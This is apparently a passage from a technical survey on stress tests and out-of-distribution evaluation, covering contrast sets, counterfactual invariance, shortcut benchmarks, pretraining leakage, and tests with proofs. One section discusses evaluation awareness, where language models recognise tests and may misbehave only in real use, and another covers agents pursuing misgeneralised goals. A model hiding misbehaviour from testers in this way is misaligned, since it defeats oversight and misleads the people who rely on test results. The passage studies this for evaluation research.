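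BERT failed 84.8% of the cases in the last row, even though it correctly classified 91.5% of the sentences with a negation in its ordinary validation data. The validation score depends on which kinds of negation are common in film reviews, whereas the template tests only one kind. For the same reason, a failure rate on a template doesn't estimate how often users will see an error.

All three commercial services passed a simple fairness test, in which the correct label for sentences such as "I am a black woman" is neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that passing doesn't mean the services are fair, only that they aren't unfair enough to fail such a simple test.

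### Edits that change the right answer

A model that ignores its input passes every invariance test, so to catch it the tester has to edit the input in a way that changes the right answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to test examples, usually ones that changed the right answer. An original example and its edited versions form a *contrast set*, and a model is *consistent* on the set if it gets all of them right.

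They did this for ten language datasets. On DROP, a reading test that requires counting, sorting and arithmetic, the best available kind of model scored 79.9 on the original questions and 54.2 on the edited ones. It was consistent on only 39% of the sets. On IMDb film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%.

The edits could have made the examples harder, so researchers who hadn't written them also took the test. They scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones. On Quoref, a test of what names and pronouns refer to, their scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so added difficulty may explain part of the model's drop.

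The most revealing result comes from a test of a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the words from "with" onwards belong to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", they belong to "demanded". A parser that always picks the same word gets exactly one sentence of each such pair right. The tested parser got both right in 17.3% of pairs, so it mostly ignored what came after "with". That would be hard to notice in an ordinary test set, where few sentences share the same verb, noun and preposition.

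Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. Inconsistent answers show that a model has got the task wrong somewhere, but experts can't label every possible input near an example, so a consistent model may still fail on an edit outside the set.

### When does a pass carry over to new environments?

So far, a pass is only a fact about pairs of inputs. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out when it also implies something about accuracy in a new environment. Let $Z$ be the thing that shouldn't matter, and let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been if $Z$ had taken the value $z$ and nothing else had been different. A predictor $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if

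$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

Invariance tests check a sample of such pairs.

Suppose the task is to predict a film's star rating $Y$ from the text of a review, and $Z$ is the film's genre. The reviewer writes the text to explain the rating, so the label causes the input. On one website, fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror films, and on another they don't. Veitch and colleagues consider new environments where only the link between $Y$ and $Z$ may change. Ratings and genres still affect the text in the same way, and each rating is as common as before.

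A counterfactually invariant predictor uses only the part of the text that genre doesn't influence. For a given rating, that part follows the same distribution on both websites. The joint distribution of prediction and rating,

$$P(f(X), Y) = P(Y)\,P(f(X) \mid Y),$$

is therefore the same too, and so is the error rate. The pass implies that the error won't change, not that it is low.

The argument needs more assumptions when the input causes the label. Let $Y$ now be whether readers find a product review helpful, which they decide after reading the text, and let $Z$ be the review's sentiment. Some third factor, such as the type of product, may affect both sentiment and helpfulness. The invariant predictor with the lowest training error is still the best invariant predictor in the new environment if the link between sentiment and helpfulness is purely spurious and the third factor's effect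 on helpfulness simply adds to the text's effect.

Invariance can also be the wrong goal. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, and detail may help readers on every website. Because sentiment affects length, a counterfactually invariant predictor has to ignore length, even if using it would improve predictions on every website. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor doesn't, in general, have the lowest worst-case error. It does if the association is purely spurious and every value of $Z$ in the training data occurs with more than one label.

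A real stress test also checks less than the definition of counterfactual invariance requires. If a tester swaps "great" for "bad", the review's word count stays the same, so a model that relies on word count may pass without being counterfactually invariant.

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews. In one experiment, sentiment matched the helpfulness label in 30% of the training reviews, so BERT learned to predict the opposite of the sentiment. When sentiment matched the label in 80% of the test reviews, BERT did worse than random guessing. A penalty that discouraged any statistical dependence between sentiment and prediction made BERT much more robust. When the label causes the text, the right penalty allows dependence that the label explains. Using the wrong penalty in that case made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives. A team therefore has to know whether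 the text causes the label or the label causes the text, which it can't determine from the reviews alone.

### Five shortcuts in question answering

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked the same models on new datasets and on stress tests, then compared the rankings to see whether the two methods detect the same problems. The models answer a question by picking out words from a given passage, and all had learned from SQuAD, a standard collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. Five were among the thirty most downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and the researchers trained the rest themselves.

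Earlier research had documented five shortcuts in such models. One is to prefer candidate answers that stand close to words from the question. The others concern words shared by question and passage, matching keywords, matching named entities, and the length of the answer. For each shortcut, Štefánik and colleagues measured a model's reliance in three steps:

1. Split SQuAD's validation questions into those that the shortcut answers correctly and those that it doesn't.
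2. Measure the model's accuracy on each group.
3. Calculate the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. A fall from 90% to 81%, for example, is a drop of 10%.

This needs no new data, because the questions come from the familiar distribution. They then ranked the models by average reliance on the five shortcuts, from least to most, and compared this with the ranking by accuracy on each of five out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of model pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

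For the last column of the table, the researchers also trained a new model on each dataset and measured how much it relied on the same shortcuts.

| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking ($\tau$) | Average drop for a model trained on this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD validation data (ID) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
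| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

(One of the paper's tables gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA, which leaves the order unchanged.)

TriviaQA puts about 90% of pairs in the same order as the shortcut ranking. NaturalQuestions does so for 55%, which is barely above the 50% expected by chance and much worse than the 85% that testers would get from SQuAD's own validation data without collecting anything new. With so few models, small differences such as 0.70 against 0.75 probably mean little, but the gap between the top four rows and the bottom two is large.

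Even when the overall correlation is high, the model that scores best on an OOD dataset may not be the most robust. On three of the five OOD datasets, the top model differed from the one that ranked first on the shortcut test. Choosing the top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean choosing one that relies on shortcuts 23% more than the best available model.

One explanation is that the datasets share their shortcuts. A model trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD itself, so those shortcuts must work well in both datasets. A model may therefore score well on such a dataset by using the shortcut the tester wants to detect, as on the misspecified splits that Salaudeen and colleagues described. But shared shortcuts can't be the full explanation, because TriviaQA and SearchQA have almost the same values in the last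 column, yet one is the best detector in the table and the other is nearly the worst.

Štefánik and colleagues suspect that format matters too. SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections and NaturalQuestions' passages contain references, while SQuAD's have neither. A model's score on the first two datasets may mainly reflect how well it handles the unfamiliar layout. The researchers haven't tested this hypothesis, for example by removing the markers.

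Questions that a shortcut can't answer may be harder for other reasons, in which case even a model that uses no shortcuts would score lower on them. The shortcut scores' correlation of 0.70 with ordinary accuracy suggests that the shortcut ranking partly reflects how good the models are in general.

### Shortcuts found through a model's errors

The question-answering experiment depended on a list of known shortcuts. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, instead built a list from a model's mistakes. They started with GPT-4o's wrong answers to 11,225 multiple-choice questions about images. GPT-4o then flagged 1,717 of these errors as possibly due to a shortcut, such as treating an umbrella as a sign of rain in a sunny scene. Human reviewers agreed in 194 cases.

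For each of the 194 suspected shortcuts, Yang and colleagues used an image generator to make ten pictures with the feature and ten without it. They kept a shortcut if at least one of three models was at least 30 points more accurate on the pictures without the feature, which left 124.

On the original photographs for these 124 questions, the best of 15 vision-language models scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On randomly chosen questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. GPT-4o had already failed all 124 questions, and similar models are likely to make similar mistakes, so the below-chance result is less damning than it looks. On the generated pictures that contain the misleading feature, GPT-4o scored 47.0% and the best model scored 51.5%.

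Some of the 124 may also have qualified by chance, since ten pictures per group is a small sample. A model that was right half the time on both groups would still show the required gap in about 13% of cases. With three such independent models, at least one would show it in about a third of cases.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on the generated pictures for some of the shortcuts and tested it on photographs for the others. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its overall performance fell by about 14%. They suggest that the model learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene. It may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which is wrong in every question of this kind. That would also explain why it got worse at ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

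### Moving the coin

Stress tests can also examine what goal an agent has learned to pursue. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" therefore earned the same reward, so testing on such levels could not show which goal an agent had learned.

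When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging enemies competently. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

The test needs a baseline because an agent heading for the end of the level may run into the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the relocated coin in 59.13% of them, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference may simply come from the first agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

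When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing it anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find it everywhere. More variation was needed in mazes, where a mouse trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading for that corner until the cheese's position varied over quite a large region around it.

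In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward never distinguished colour from shape, so neither choice is an error by that standard. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general lemma that if the training environment is ambiguous between two goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one in new environments.

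Moving the coin can distinguish between two goals only if they lead to different behaviour once the coin has moved. The CoinRun agent could have been heading right or looking for the tall wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to support the first explanation.

Newer tests measure more than how much reward an agent misses. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses "distinguishing levels", where the true goal and a suspected substitute call for different behaviour, and scores each agent on both goals. A low score on the true goal and a high one on the substitute indicates that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, while low scores on both would suggest that it is lost. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from over 100 training procedures, each in more than 250 new environments,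 and tries to predict what an agent will pursue from how it was trained.

### Unsuspected shortcuts and training to the test

All of these tests depend on someone guessing what might go wrong, and a checklist improves the guesses. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to find faults in a model. Those without help tested about three capabilities each and found 2.2 serious bugs on average, while those with a list of capabilities and the template tool tested about eight and found 6.2. Even a team at Microsoft, whose sentiment service had already been tested and repaired many times, found many new bugs in a five-hour session. But the list of capabilities is also a set of guesses, and nobody knows how many shortcuts it leaves out.

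Passing one stress test is weak evidence that a model will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, then gave them a dozen stress tests. One of these, HANS, consists of sentence pairs in which overlapping words are misleading. Correlations between scores on HANS and scores on the other tests ranged from −0.1 to 0.2.

An edit can leave traces that change the model's answer, such as a smudge where software removed a chest tube from an X-ray. Testing the model on unedited X-rays from patients with and without tubes avoids this, but the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how ill they are.

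Once a test is public, developers can also train for it. If they know about the coin, they can vary its position during training, and if they know that the linear unit tests shuffle the spurious inputs, they can shuffle them in training too. Both are sensible repairs, but passing the test afterwards shows only that the repair worked, not that the training method can find invariant features without the developer first identifying the shortcut. Yang and colleagues partly addressed this by holding back whole shortcuts rather than just images. D'Amour and colleagues recommend developing good practice for building new stress tests for each application instead of settling on fixed benchmarks.

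New datasets still have an advantage, because a model can fail on them for reasons nobody had thought of. A tester can then use a hint from such a failure to design a stress test. For example, after seeing support devices in the X-rays that OODSelect picked out, a tester can compare X-rays that differ in the device and as little else as possible.

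## What is out-of-distribution for a model trained on web data?

It is often impossible to say what is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model trained on web data. A test environment is new only relative to the training data, and web data may contain almost anything. Someone who trains a small network on Coloured MNIST knows every image in its training set, but CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, is usually trained on at least 400 million captioned images. A tester might show CLIP pencil sketches to see how it handles an unfamiliar style, but its training data probably included plenty of sketches. A high score may then be an in-distribution (ID) result mistaken for an OOD one.

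### Leakage from ImageNet

Smaller models can have the same problem. Most networks in DomainBed started from weights pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. When the hidden environment also consists of photographs of everyday objects, the network has already learned from similar images and labels.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, looked for this leakage by training networks in two ways. Linear probing trains only the last layer and so relies on the pretrained features, while fine-tuning updates the whole network and so relies more on the training environments. If the network can learn something useful about the hidden environment from the training ones, fine-tuning should do better.

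| Hidden environment | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| Office-Home, photographs | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| Office-Home, average of four | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| VLCS, average of four | 76.0% | 77.1% |

Training the rest of the network didn't help or made results worse on photographs, but it added 31 points on sketches, which look very different from ImageNet. In most of the environments where Yu and colleagues measured resemblance to ImageNet, linear probing did better when the resemblance was closer.

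The comparison suggests that much of the score on photographs comes from pretraining, whereas DomainBed was supposed to measure what a method learns from the training environments. It doesn't prove that ImageNet contains the test images, because fine-tuning can also damage good pretrained features.

The pattern reversed when the network had been pretrained on images without labels (self-supervised pretraining). On Office-Home, linear probing then scored 43.4% and fine-tuning 57.3%. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of less leakage. The reversal may also occur because a single layer has more trouble using features learned without labels.

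### More than one hidden environment

Model selection is a second source of leakage, because researchers can choose hyperparameters by looking at the hidden environment or limit the search in advance to settings that worked there before.

Yu and colleagues measured this gain on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in six contexts, such as grass or water. Choosing the best setting separately for each of three hidden contexts raised average accuracy by 1.26 points over choosing with validation data from the training contexts. That is more than any method's lead over ERM in DomainBed. The gain fell to 0.72 points when one setting had to serve all three contexts. Some reduction was inevitable, since one shared setting can't beat the best setting for each context, but across four such experiments on two datasets, the gain fell by 35% to 79%.

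The revised protocol therefore uses self-supervised pretraining, and it holds out two environments at once in the two datasets that have six. It leaves out the Terra Incognita camera-trap photographs because their scores fluctuated too much. The table shows the average accuracy of seven of the ten methods, with ranks among all ten in brackets. The last column gives results for a vision transformer (ViT), a newer type of network.

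| Method | Old protocol | Revised, ResNet-50 | Revised, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9% (1) | 69.0% (1) | 73.8% (1) |
| CORAL | 70.9% (2) | 67.8% (3) | 71.9% (3) |
| Fishr | 70.2% (3) | 65.4% (8) | 71.8% (6) |
| SagNet | 70.2% (4) | 65.2% (9) | 71.2% (9) |
| ERM | 69.6% (6) | 65.7% (6) | 71.8% (5) |
| RSC | 69.0% (7) | 67.9% (2) | 72.0% (2) |
| IRM | 67.5% (9) | 65.5% (7) | 71.6% (7) |

Fishr and SagNet, which both look for some form of invariance, beat ERM under the old protocol but not under the revised one. RSC moved from seventh place to second. These ranks exaggerate the differences, since only 0.8 points separate second place from ninth in the last column. Yu and colleagues also tried fewer hyperparameter settings than DomainBed and took most of the old scores from other researchers' runs, so leakage may not explain every change in rank.

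A better check is to train networks from scratch, which rules out leakage from pretraining. The ranking of methods trained from scratch had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the ranking under supervised pretraining, and of 0.58 and 0.60 with the two self-supervised rankings. This favours the revised protocol, but none of these correlations is significantly different from zero at the 5% level, which with only ten methods requires a correlation of about 0.65.

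IRM remains slightly behind ERM after the revision. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of its training and doesn't try to find invariant features, came first under every protocol, including training from scratch.

### Splitting the test by what the model already knows

Many newer methods start from CLIP, so a protocol that excludes strong pretraining says little about them. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, kept the pretrained model and divided the test images instead. Before any fine-tuning, they gave each image $I$ an alignment score,

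$$\text{alignment}(I,T) = \frac{f_I(I)\cdot f_T(T)}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|},$$

where $T$ is a caption with the correct label, such as "a photo of a dog", and $f_I$ and $f_T$ are the parts of CLIP that turn images and text into lists of numbers. The score is high if CLIP already places the image close to its correct label.

They discarded images that scored below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and images above 0.4, where the label was often written in the picture. They split the rest at 0.21, the point where accuracy began to rise clearly. They call the images above it "in-pretraining" and the ones below it "out-of-pretraining". The methods trained on the complete training environments, and only the test images were split. These are average accuracies over five DomainBed datasets:

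| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| SWAD | 78.6% | 51.1% |
| MIRO | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| Oracle, trained on all environments | 91.0% | 75.8% |

MIRO and CLIPood both keep the fine-tuned model close to the original CLIP. CLIPood scores 6.3 points below the oracle on well-aligned images and 18.7 points below it on poorly aligned ones. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly use what CLIP learned in pre-training and learn few new features that generalise. ERM scores lower than the original CLIP on both groups of images, so ordinary fine-tuning apparently destroyed more useful features than it added.

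The results for the separate datasets complicate this conclusion, because most of the shortfall comes from one of them. On the poorly aligned camera-trap photographs, CLIPood scores 19.9% and the oracle 83.2%. Without that dataset, the average shortfall on poorly aligned images drops from 18.7 points to 7.6. On Office-Home, CLIPood beats the oracle, with 63.9% against 61.9%.

"Out-of-pretraining" is also a stronger name than the score justifies. A low score may mean that CLIP's training data contained nothing similar, or that CLIP learned similar images badly. On every dataset except the camera traps, images with small labelled objects tended to score lower. Teterwak and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, for the closest match to each test image. The closeness of that match predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much less well than alignment did. The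 split is a good way to measure what fine-tuning adds, but it can't establish that an environment is new.

### Removing a style from the training data

The more direct approach is to control the training data. Earlier researchers had removed near-duplicates of test images from CLIP's training data, and CLIP still did well on sketches and paintings, but other sketches and paintings remained in the data. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed sketches and paintings altogether.

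They labelled 19,000 random web images by hand, counting those with fine, realistic texture as natural and sketches, paintings and graphics with simplified texture as renditions. They trained classifiers on most of these labels, then ran the classifiers on about 200 million images from LAION-400M, with near-duplicates removed. By the classifiers' estimate, 13.9% of these images were renditions. The share was still 11.8% in the version from which the earlier researchers had removed close matches to the test sets. In ImageNet, it was 1.2%.

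With a strict threshold, the classifier picked out 57 million natural images. CLIP trained only on these did noticeably worse on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training examples in the test style explain a significant part of CLIP's usual performance. They also trained CLIP on mixtures of the two kinds of image in varying proportions and sizes, and found that training on one kind gives some ability on the other.

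On a separate sample of web images, 95% of those the filter accepted were natural, so nearly three million of the 57 million may be something else. But any renditions among them would have helped the model at test time, so a perfect filter would probably have led to a larger drop.

This experiment has the clearest definition of novelty so far, because people decided which images were new by looking at them, without knowing how well the model would do. But it requires access to the training data and enough computing power to retrain CLIP. It also tests only diversity shift, where the test images look unfamiliar. The filtered data may still contain shortcuts, such as grass in the background of cow photos.

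### OODBench's statistical case

Outsiders can't filter the training data of GPT-4o or Gemini, but Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that statistics can still show that test data are out-of-distribution (OOD) for such models. Their benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a photograph contains a certain object. An image-object pair counts as OOD if the object is incidental to the scene or has an unusual form.

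To find such pairs, they use CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that score how well a name fits an image. A pair becomes a candidate if its score is below 0.05 or if the name of another object scores higher. Pairs flagged by both models form the hard set, and pairs flagged by one form the simple set. People then inspect a sample. (As written, the second rule is very broad. If an image contains five kinds of object, at most one can have the highest score, so at least four become candidates.)

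The argument has three steps:

1. **Training data.** Lin and colleagues examined 50 open models that had trained on COCO, a standard photo collection, and whose training data are public. They applied the OODBench rules to COCO's training images and checked whether the models' training text for each image mentioned the flagged object. For 49 of the 50 models, they could say with 95% confidence that it did so for at most 5% of the pairs. They infer that at least 89% of comparable models would meet this criterion.
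2. **Transfer to the benchmark.** OODBench uses COCO's validation images, which are different photographs. A statistical test found that the flagged pairs from the two sets differed by less than a tolerance based on random splits of the training pairs, so the result from the first step should carry over.
3. **Closed models.** GPT-4o and Gemini did worse on the OOD pairs than on the ID pairs. In 2,000 random reshufflings of the two labels, no drop was as large as the real one. The drops were also similar in size to those of two open models.

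The first step is the strongest because it uses actual training data, but its lower bound of 89% is too high. The calculation treats the 50 models as independent, although they come from only 14 families, whose members often share training data. If each family counted once and one family failed, the lower bound would be 66%. The step also shows only that the text for a particular image didn't mention the object. If a caption omits the bottle on a dinner table, the model may still have learned about bottles on tables from thousands of other images.

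The second step implies that if the benchmark's pairs are statistically indistinguishable from pairs in COCO's training images, and the open models trained on those images, then the photographs are in-distribution for these models. The question about an object that nobody mentioned may still be new. This is an unusual meaning of OOD, and much narrower than a shift to a new hospital. The first two steps also cover only COCO, while OODBench includes photographs from driving datasets.

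### Is a drop in accuracy evidence of novelty?

Only the third step applies to GPT-4o and Gemini, and it uses a drop in accuracy to identify data as OOD. GPT-4o answered 92.0% of the ID questions correctly, 73.4% of the simple set and 65.1% of the hard set, where guessing would give 50%. New data can cause such a drop, but so can small or partly hidden objects that were just as common in training.

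Suppose a third of the images in a collection are hard, and a model gets 60% of them right and 90% of the rest. Sorting the images perfectly by difficulty produces a 30-point drop in accuracy, even if they all come from the model's training distribution. With enough images, random reshuffling would almost never produce such a drop. The reshuffling test in OODBench therefore shows that the two groups differ, which the selection already made likely. Lin and colleagues also exclude flagged pairs from the ID set, so difficult questions are missing from that set and concentrated in the other.

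The inference is circular if the drop in accuracy is the only evidence. The benchmark's designers select pairs that image-text models handle badly, find that other image-text models also handle them badly, and conclude that the pairs are OOD. Replacing both scoring models with two others changed the tested models' accuracy by about two points or less, so the result doesn't depend on using CLIP and BLIP-2. But all four scoring models learned to match images with text, and they may all perform badly on the same kinds of pairs.

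The comparison with open models adds little. GPT-4o's drop in accuracy differed from the open models' average drop by 4.7 to 6.1 points, but Lin and colleagues count the drops as equivalent because the difference was within their tolerance of 7.0 points. They based this tolerance on the variation between the open models, of which there were only two.

One of their own experiments suggests another cause for part of the drop. When they asked the models to reason step by step, accuracy on the hard set rose from 59.1% to 69.3% for InternVL2 and from 63.5% to 73.5% for Gemini. A new prompt doesn't change the training data, so a lack of relevant training can't be the whole explanation. (GPT-4o got worse with the same prompt.)

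Lin and colleagues distinguish OOD data from hard examples, which come from sparse regions of the training distribution. For comparison, they built a set of hard examples from COCO. If models behaved differently on the two sets, that would show that the sets are difficult in different ways, but not that either is outside the training distribution.

Testers can avoid circularity by deciding what counts as new before they measure accuracy, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with style. For a closed model, they could use photographs taken after its training ended, although these may resemble older ones. A benchmark of difficult images is useful even without this step, because anyone who wants to put a vision-language model in a car should know that it often misses common objects, whatever the cause.

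### Language models trained on known data

Researchers can determine what is new to a language model by training a small one from scratch. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* Their models learned to transform strings of letters, for example by replacing each letter with one further along in the alphabet or moving the letters to new positions. The training examples included the intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought.

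The models did almost perfectly on the combinations of operations they had trained on and failed almost completely on new ones. They also failed on strings of a different length from those in training. Sometimes the steps they wrote looked reasonable but the answer was wrong. A small amount of training on the new kind of problem largely fixed the failures. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a slight increase in the range of problems familiar to the model, not as real generalisation.

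The experiment is convincing for these small models because the researchers knew everything in their training data, but its conclusion is harder to apply to large models. Training on only a few letter operations does little to favour a general procedure, whereas a large model is trained on many tasks that share parts. Some of the tests also used an operation that was missing from training, and no learner could work out what it does from its name. A fairer test of reasoning would define the operation in words, but these models had never learned English.

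A model can produce fluent intermediate steps without having learned a rule, so fluent steps don't show that it has learned one. This caution also applies to large models, but experiments on small models can't establish how often the problem occurs in large ones.

### Benchmarks for reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning a large language model is a compromise between these two situations, because researchers know the fine-tuning data but usually not the pretraining data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, studied reinforcement learning (RL) with a reward for correct final answers. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, then compared both on the test questions. The *oracle performance gap* is

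$$\text{OPG} = \frac{A_{\text{test}} - A_{\text{train}}}{A_{\text{test}}},$$

where $A_{\text{train}}$ and $A_{\text{test}}$ are the accuracies of the two copies. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights:

| Benchmark | Before RL | RL on training questions | RL on test questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
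| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (healthcare) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

Training on the test questions, which would normally be cheating, made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that keeping test questions unseen is no longer enough to make a benchmark informative about generalisation.

A gap near zero may simply reflect successful in-distribution generalisation, since the training and test questions come from the same distribution. The model may also have had most of the necessary skills before RL. On MATH, a tenth of the training questions was enough to reach 73.6%. A model may have learned the solutions from the web and still need RL to reproduce them reliably, so improvement over the original model does not rule out leakage from pretraining, contrary to what Chen and colleagues argue.

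Their stress tests provide better evidence about generalisation. In one, they trained a 7B model and a smaller model on 2,000 similar problems, then tested them on five sets of 80 problems, each further in meaning from the training problems than the last. Compared with the original model, the 7B model gained 7.25 points on the closest set, but the gain shrank with each set and became a loss of 2.5 points on the furthest. The smaller model went from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75. The steady decline in both models is fairly good evidence that the benefit is limited to problems close to the training problems. The evidence that training harms performance on distant problems is weak, because 2.5 points on a set of 80 is two problems.

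Another test changed a rule of mathematics and stated the new rule in the question. For instance, if addition comes before multiplication, $2 + 3 \times 4$ is 20 instead of 14. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7B model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one. People checked 50 of the altered problems and found about 95% solvable, so faulty questions explain little of the drop.

This test works even though nobody knows exactly what the pretraining data contained, because the usual order of operations holds in nearly all mathematical writing. We can therefore be confident that the altered rule reverses a familiar pattern, much as the test environment of Coloured MNIST reverses the colours. But Chen and colleagues report these scores only for models after RL. The original model might have done just as badly, in which case pretraining would be the cause.

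### When the model can recognise a test

A language model can also detect signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or a benchmark-style question. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, moving from testing to real use is itself a distribution shift.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests and which came from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an AUC of 0.83, compared with a human baseline of 0.92. The AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing would give 0.5.

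A simple calculation shows what this could do to a test result. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it classifies a situation as a test, and misbehaves with probability $q$ otherwise. If it recognises a share $t$ of tests and mistakes a share $f$ of real interactions for tests, then

$$\frac{\text{failure rate in real use}}{\text{failure rate in tests}} = \frac{q(1-f)}{q(1-t)} = \frac{1-f}{1-t}.$$

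An AUC of 0.83 is compatible with $t = 75\%$ and $f = 25\%$, in which case failures are three times as common in real use as in tests. Normally, 300 tests without a failure would support a failure rate of at most about 1%, but here the limit would be 3%. With $t = 99\%$ and $f = 1\%$, failures would be 99 times as common in real use, and the same 300 tests would put almost no limit on the failure rate.

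This is a worst case, because Needham and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were looking at a test, and a model that can answer correctly may not use that information when nobody asks. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal whether it does, because they are all tests, and testers can only expose a model's reliance on a feature that varies, as with a shortcut learned in training. To find out, they have to vary how recognisable the tests are, for example by building some from real conversations, or monitor the model in actual use.

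## Can a test come with a proof?

A test can come with a proof for some simple kinds of model, as long as the rule that links inputs to labels stays the same. Most of the tests so far needed labelled data from the new environment, but a hospital considering the X-ray model may have thousands of its own X-rays and no reliable diagnoses for them. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) shows how to use such unlabelled data in a test that, if the model passes, proves its error at that hospital is low. This guarantee is more modest than the one behind invariant risk minimisation (IRM), because it covers one new environment at a time, and only once inputs from it are available.

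### Soundness and completeness

In testable learning with distribution shift, the learner receives labelled examples from the training environment and unlabelled examples from the new one. It then either rejects the new data or accepts them and outputs a classifier. For an error tolerance $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, it has to meet two conditions:

- *Soundness*: with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the learner accepts, its classifier's error in the new environment is at most $\epsilon$.
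- *Completeness*: if the inputs have the same distribution in both environments, the learner accepts with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Each condition is trivial to satisfy on its own, since a learner that always rejects is sound and one that always accepts is complete. Neither condition assumes anything about the new inputs.

The tests by Klivans and colleagues look only for differences between the two input distributions that could make the classifier wrong. They point out that checking whether the distributions are equal would take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of input variables, even in simple cases.

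Soundness limits how often the learner accepts a bad environment, but not what share of its acceptances are bad. Suppose $\delta$ is 1% and a team runs the test at 100 hospitals where the model fails. On average, at most one will pass, but every pass will be wrong. The team can reduce $\delta$ by combining repeated runs.

### A test for half-spaces

A *half-space* is a classifier with a flat boundary:

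$$f(x) = \operatorname{sign}(v \cdot x - \tau),$$

where $v$ is the direction the boundary faces and $\tau$ is its distance from the centre of the data. In the easiest case, $\tau = 0$, the training inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and one half-space labels every example correctly in both environments. With two inputs, the boundary is a line through the centre, and the test works like this:

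1. Use the labelled data to learn the line to within a small angle, say 1°.
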